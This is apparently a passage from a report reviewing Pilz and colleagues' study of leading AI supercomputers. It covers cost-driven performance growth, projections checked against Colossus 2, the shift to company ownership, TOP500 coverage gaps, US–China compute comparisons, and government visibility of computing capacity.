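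Rising spending is a stronger explanation. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9× a year and their performance grew 2.5×, so performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year. With flat budgets, their performance would have grown more slowly than that of the TOP500. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, 35 times as much. By contrast, the American government paid about $600 million for Frontier and about the same for El Capitan two years later.

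The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high. Costs for the early leaders were often reported prices, while costs for the later ones were mostly calculated, and this difference makes costs appear to rise faster than they did. But the error would have to be very large for chips to be the main cause.

### Checking the extrapolations

Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to 2030, starting from Colossus. Their projections for June 2026 can now be compared with Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis and belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The published projections reflect one year of growth, but June 2026 is 15 months after March 2025, so the table includes a column for the full 15 months.

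| June 2026 | Study's figure | With 15 months' growth | Colossus 2, Epoch AI's estimate | Colossus 2, adjusted to the study's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 630,000 | 1,112,000 | about the same |
| Chips | 300,000 | 360,000 | 440,000 | 440,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 710 MW | 946 MW | 1,040–1,320 MW |
| Cost | $14 billion | $16 billion | $35.8 billion | $25 billion |

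The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which takes its chip counts from a company filing. Three differences in method affect the comparison:

- Epoch AI now counts H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, while the extrapolation used 16-bit. This makes little difference here, because Nvidia's recent chips are all about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.
- The 946 megawatts cover computing equipment only. The study's figures include cooling and electrical losses, which add 10% by the study's own estimate for 2025 and 40% by the default in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for companies outside the largest cloud providers.
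- The $35.8 billion includes the building. Epoch AI assumes $26 billion of hardware and $12 billion of construction per gigawatt, so the hardware comes to about $25 billion.

After these adjustments, Colossus 2 has nearly 1.8 times the computing power and about 1.6 times the cost that the trend implied. The extrapolation was too low, but not by a large margin for a forecast based on one machine. Epoch AI has since fitted a trend to the successive records for the largest site, starting in August 2024, and found growth of 3.3× a year. When it varied the data to allow for errors in its estimates, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1×, so the study's 2.5× remains possible.

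Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Even so, planned construction keeps up with the study's trend until 2028. The study's figure for June 2028 is 3 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Meta's Hyperion site that January. The largest site by power will be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2.26 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

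The study's figures for June 2030 are 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion. The cost is consistent with the power, since the hardware for a 9-gigawatt site would cost $170–195 billion at Epoch AI's current prices. The performance would equal that of 20 million H100s, or about that of all the AI chips sold through the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues thought the money and the chips were attainable, and estimated that the machine would need between 1% and 27% of the AI chips made in 2030. They considered power the most likely obstacle, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much.

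No site in Epoch AI's data comes close to 9 gigawatts. This is only weak evidence against the extrapolation, because Epoch AI only includes sites where construction has begun, and these are usually due to be finished within two or three years. Companies may also avoid needing that much power at one site by training models across several campuses, as Pilz and colleagues expect. The largest single site could then fall behind the trend while the computing power available for a training run kept growing.

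## Who owns the largest machines, and which are missing from each record?

Companies own about 80% of the performance in Epoch AI's dataset but only three of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 list. Many company machines are missing from both records because their owners don't submit them to the TOP500 and publish too little for researchers to add them to the dataset. The shift towards company ownership is too large for these gaps to explain, though they make its exact size uncertain.

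### Ownership in the dataset

Pilz and colleagues classed a machine as private if a company owns it, and as public if a government body or university does. They classed it as mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if it is a company project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government. Measured by 16-bit performance, the private share rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed machines made up the rest. Counting each machine at its fastest precision raises the 2025 private share to about 85%.

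The 16-bit performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7× a year (90% interval 2.5–2.9×), while that of the leading public machines grew 1.9× a year (1.6–2.2×). If both sectors had grown at the same rate, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

Public machines fell behind company machines because their chip counts grew more slowly, not because their chips were worse. The number of chips rose 1.11× a year in the leading public machines and 1.83× in the leading company ones, which over six years is less than a doubling for public machines and a 38-fold increase for company ones. Performance per chip, measured at each machine's fastest precision, rose 1.75× a year in public machines and 1.65× in company ones. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public machine in the study, had 22% of Colossus's performance. Measured in H100-equivalents, it has about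 4% of the performance of Colossus 2.

Companies also built more machines. A government usually builds a few for research, but a large technology company may build dozens, because it has to train models and serve millions of users.

Because coverage is so low, a few large machines could distort the shares. Colossus accounts for about 16% of the dataset's 16-bit performance, and the poorly documented cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, accounts for another 8%. Removing both would lower the private share only to about 74%.

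### Ownership on the TOP500 list

The TOP500's top ten for November 2026 looks very different. The sector labels below come from the June data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), which lists the same ten machines in the same order.

| Rank | Machine | Site or owner | TOP500's sector label | HPL (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | Research | 2.198 |
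| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Research | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Research | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | Research | 1.012 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Research | 1.000 |
| 6 | HPC7 | Eni, an Italian energy company | Industry | 0.572 |
| 7 | Eagle | Microsoft | Industry | 0.561 |
| 8 | HPC6 | Eni | Industry | 0.478 |
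| 9 | Fugaku | RIKEN, a Japanese research institute | Research | 0.442 |
| 10 | Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Research | 0.435 |

The three company machines in the top ten supply 16% of its combined performance. Counting only the entries labeled "Industry" would undercount company machines, because some have other labels. In June, machines belonging to the cloud companies Nebius and Core42 ranked 15th and 18th, and both were labeled "Others".

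Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to enter the TOP500. Running HPL, the list's benchmark, takes machines and engineers away from training and serving AI models, which earn money. A company that wants publicity can write a blog post about one machine and stay vague about the rest, so that competitors learn less.

Lost machine time is probably the smaller obstacle. Meuer and colleagues give problem sizes and speeds that imply Eagle's run took about half an hour and LineShine's about four and a half hours. Preparing and tuning a run takes longer, but Microsoft and Eni evidently thought the effort worthwhile.

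### What would Colossus score?

Colossus would almost certainly lead the TOP500 if its owner submitted it. It has no listed HPL score, but Eagle's gives a rough estimate because the two machines use similar chips. Eagle reached 561.2 petaflop/s with 14,400 H100s, or 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, Colossus's 200,000 chips would reach 7.8 exaflop/s, which is 3.5 times LineShine's score and slightly more than the top five machines combined.

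This estimate ignores losses at larger scale. Colossus has 14 times as many chips as Eagle, and communication between chips tends to take a larger share of the time in bigger machines. Rates also vary among smaller machines with H200s, which have the same 64-bit speed as H100s. Based on chip counts worked out from core counts, Core42's Maximus-02 gets about 31 teraflop/s per chip, Nebius's ISEG2 about 41 and Japan's ABCI 3.0 about 44. Those rates would put Colossus between 6.1 and 8.7 exaflop/s. To score below LineShine, it would have to average less than 11 teraflop/s per chip, or 28% of Eagle's rate.

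Any score in that range would rank first, but no machine in the November top ten belongs to xAI or its successor, so Colossus as a whole is not on the list.

### How much is missing from the dataset?

Pilz and colleagues based their coverage estimate of 10–20% on four comparisons. The dataset covers about 1.2 million of the 9.6 to 13.1 million chips that public sources suggest manufacturers had made. It also covers about 15% of the chips owned by eight large companies, and 10–20% of China's computing power. The researchers then looked for the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for 12. They found none for OpenAI's GPT-4o or for any of the three Claude models on the list.

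Coverage varies widely between companies. The totals below are public estimates for the end of 2024, and some contradict each other. The estimates for Amazon, Google and Tencent count only chips bought that year.

| Company | Nvidia chips, public estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
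| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The dataset also includes very few of Google's own TPUs. It has 95,000, less than 4% of the more than 4 million that Google had probably made. Nvidia and AMD benefit from publicity about their customers' machines because it attracts more customers. Google mostly keeps its TPUs in its own data centres and has less reason to describe them.

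The table can show a zero even where the researchers knew of machines. For example, Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because Amazon didn't say whether each was on one campus.

### Could the gaps have produced the ownership trend?

The researchers think their dataset covers government machines much better than company ones. Suppose it included half of all public capacity but only a tenth of private capacity. The true private share, excluding mixed machines, would then have been about 77% in 2019 and 96% in 2025. Companies would already have been well ahead in 2019, and their share would have risen by half as many percentage points as in the dataset. But the ratio of private to public performance would still have risen eightfold, as it did in the dataset, so uneven coverage can't explain that rise unless the coverage changed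 over time.

The dataset's coverage might have changed if companies became keener to advertise their machines during the AI boom. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies are less likely than public owners to publish details, so the data may even understate the shift toward private ownership. This is a good reason to think the recorded private share is too low, but it doesn't show that companies were equally open throughout the period.

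Figures for individual chips suggest that the dataset's coverage of company machines may have roughly doubled. It includes about 12% of all Nvidia A100s, the most common chip in the dataset by 2023, and between a fifth and a third of the H100s and H200s that followed, and companies presumably own most of these chips. Halving the private total for 2025 to correct for this would leave companies with about two thirds of the performance, still far above 40%. Publicity could explain the whole rise only if coverage of company machines had grown eightfold relative to coverage of public ones.

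### An estimate from chip sales

A later estimate by Epoch AI depends much less on finding individual machines. By that estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The estimate measures computing power in H100-equivalents and includes chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

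The largest part of the work is dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Epoch AI infers that these five companies provided around half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, based on Nvidia's earnings commentary and analysts' estimates. It then divides those purchases among the five using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world total to unidentified "Other" customers.

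Since all five are companies, private owners had at least 71% of the total, and firms such as CoreWeave and xAI raise that share further. This supports the study's finding that companies dominate, although it can't be used to test the trend before 2024. Public machines are small by comparison. El Capitan has roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.3% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the third quarter of 2025.

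A ranking of companies based on the older dataset would look badly wrong next to the newer data. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most AI computing power in late 2025, largely because of its TPUs, which are among the chips the older dataset covers worst. Pilz and colleagues had avoided comparing individual companies for this kind of reason.

### The United States and China

The United States hosted about 75% of the dataset's 16-bit performance in March 2025, China about 15% and the European Union about 5%. The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure.

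| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, 16-bit FLOP/s, March 2025 | 9.1 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 4.8 |
| Dataset, H100-equivalents, March 2025 | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |
| TOP500 systems, June 2026 | 162 | 30 | 5.4 |
| TOP500 systems, November 2026 | 163 | 18 | 9.1 |

The first two ratios differ because using each machine's fastest precision, as H100-equivalents do, raises the American total by about 85% but the Chinese total by only about 15%. Presumably more of the Chinese machines have chips without a faster 8-bit mode, or have only a 16-bit figure on record. (The paper describes the American total as "almost 9 times larger", which matches neither ratio.)

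To check their Chinese data, Pilz and colleagues compared it with national totals from the market research firm IDC. The dataset covered 14% of IDC's total 16-bit performance in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Chinese performance in the dataset grew 3.5-fold in 2024 while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold, so much of the apparent growth came from better coverage. The percentages for ByteDance and Tencent are lower because the company comparison counts only chips, and many Chinese entries give a machine's performance without its chip type.

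The researchers found no comparable total for the United States, so the check can't confirm the American lead. If the dataset covers less than a fifth of American capacity, the true 16-bit lead in early 2025 was probably larger than 4.8. The changes in China's share are even less certain. In the dataset, it rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 before falling again, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was real.

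### China's absence from the TOP500 and its return

China had only 18 systems on the November 2026 list, seventh among countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But this ranking counts the fastest and slowest machines equally, and LineShine alone provides 11% of the list's total performance.

The low count also reflects years without submissions. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions. Because of concerns about military use, the United States restricted exports to the technology companies Sugon and Phytium and several national supercomputing centres by putting them on its Entity List. Pilz and colleagues think this is why Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022. Later that year the United States introduced export controls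 on AI chips, which gave owners another reason for secrecy, especially if they had smuggled chips. insideHPC's *TOP500: El Cap Stays on Top, Jupiter Joins Exascale Club* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale-class machines outside the list.

LineShine's appearance in June 2026 ended that absence at the top of the list, but few other machines have followed. TOP500 said in November that it had received no other big system from China. ServerNews's *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю* (2026) called one smaller newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators, one of the most interesting additions.

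Older Chinese machines are dropping off the TOP500. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counted 30 Chinese systems in June, 12 fewer than in November. Allowing for the new China Telecom machine, Chinese systems made up nearly half of the 27 that left the list. This probably reflects the age of the listed machines more than the country's computing power, since owners may have replaced them with ones they haven't submitted.

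### Access and government visibility

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies and xAI together had access to roughly 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also notes that Google's hardware serves cloud customers as well as Google's own researchers. Companies can also use public machines. The French company Mistral probably trained its Mistral Large model on one in Italy, Leonardo.

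University researchers can also rent from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues worry that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, costs too much for most of them. They then have to work with smaller models, which makes it harder to study the most capable ones independently. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier found that universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Much of that period predates the dataset, so changes in supercomputer ownership since 2019 can explain only part of the decline.

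The other concern is that governments may not know how much computing power their own countries have, or what companies are doing with it. The study supports this, since even a long search by specialists missed most existing capacity. The researchers suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' capacity, which might make future international agreements on AI easier to verify.
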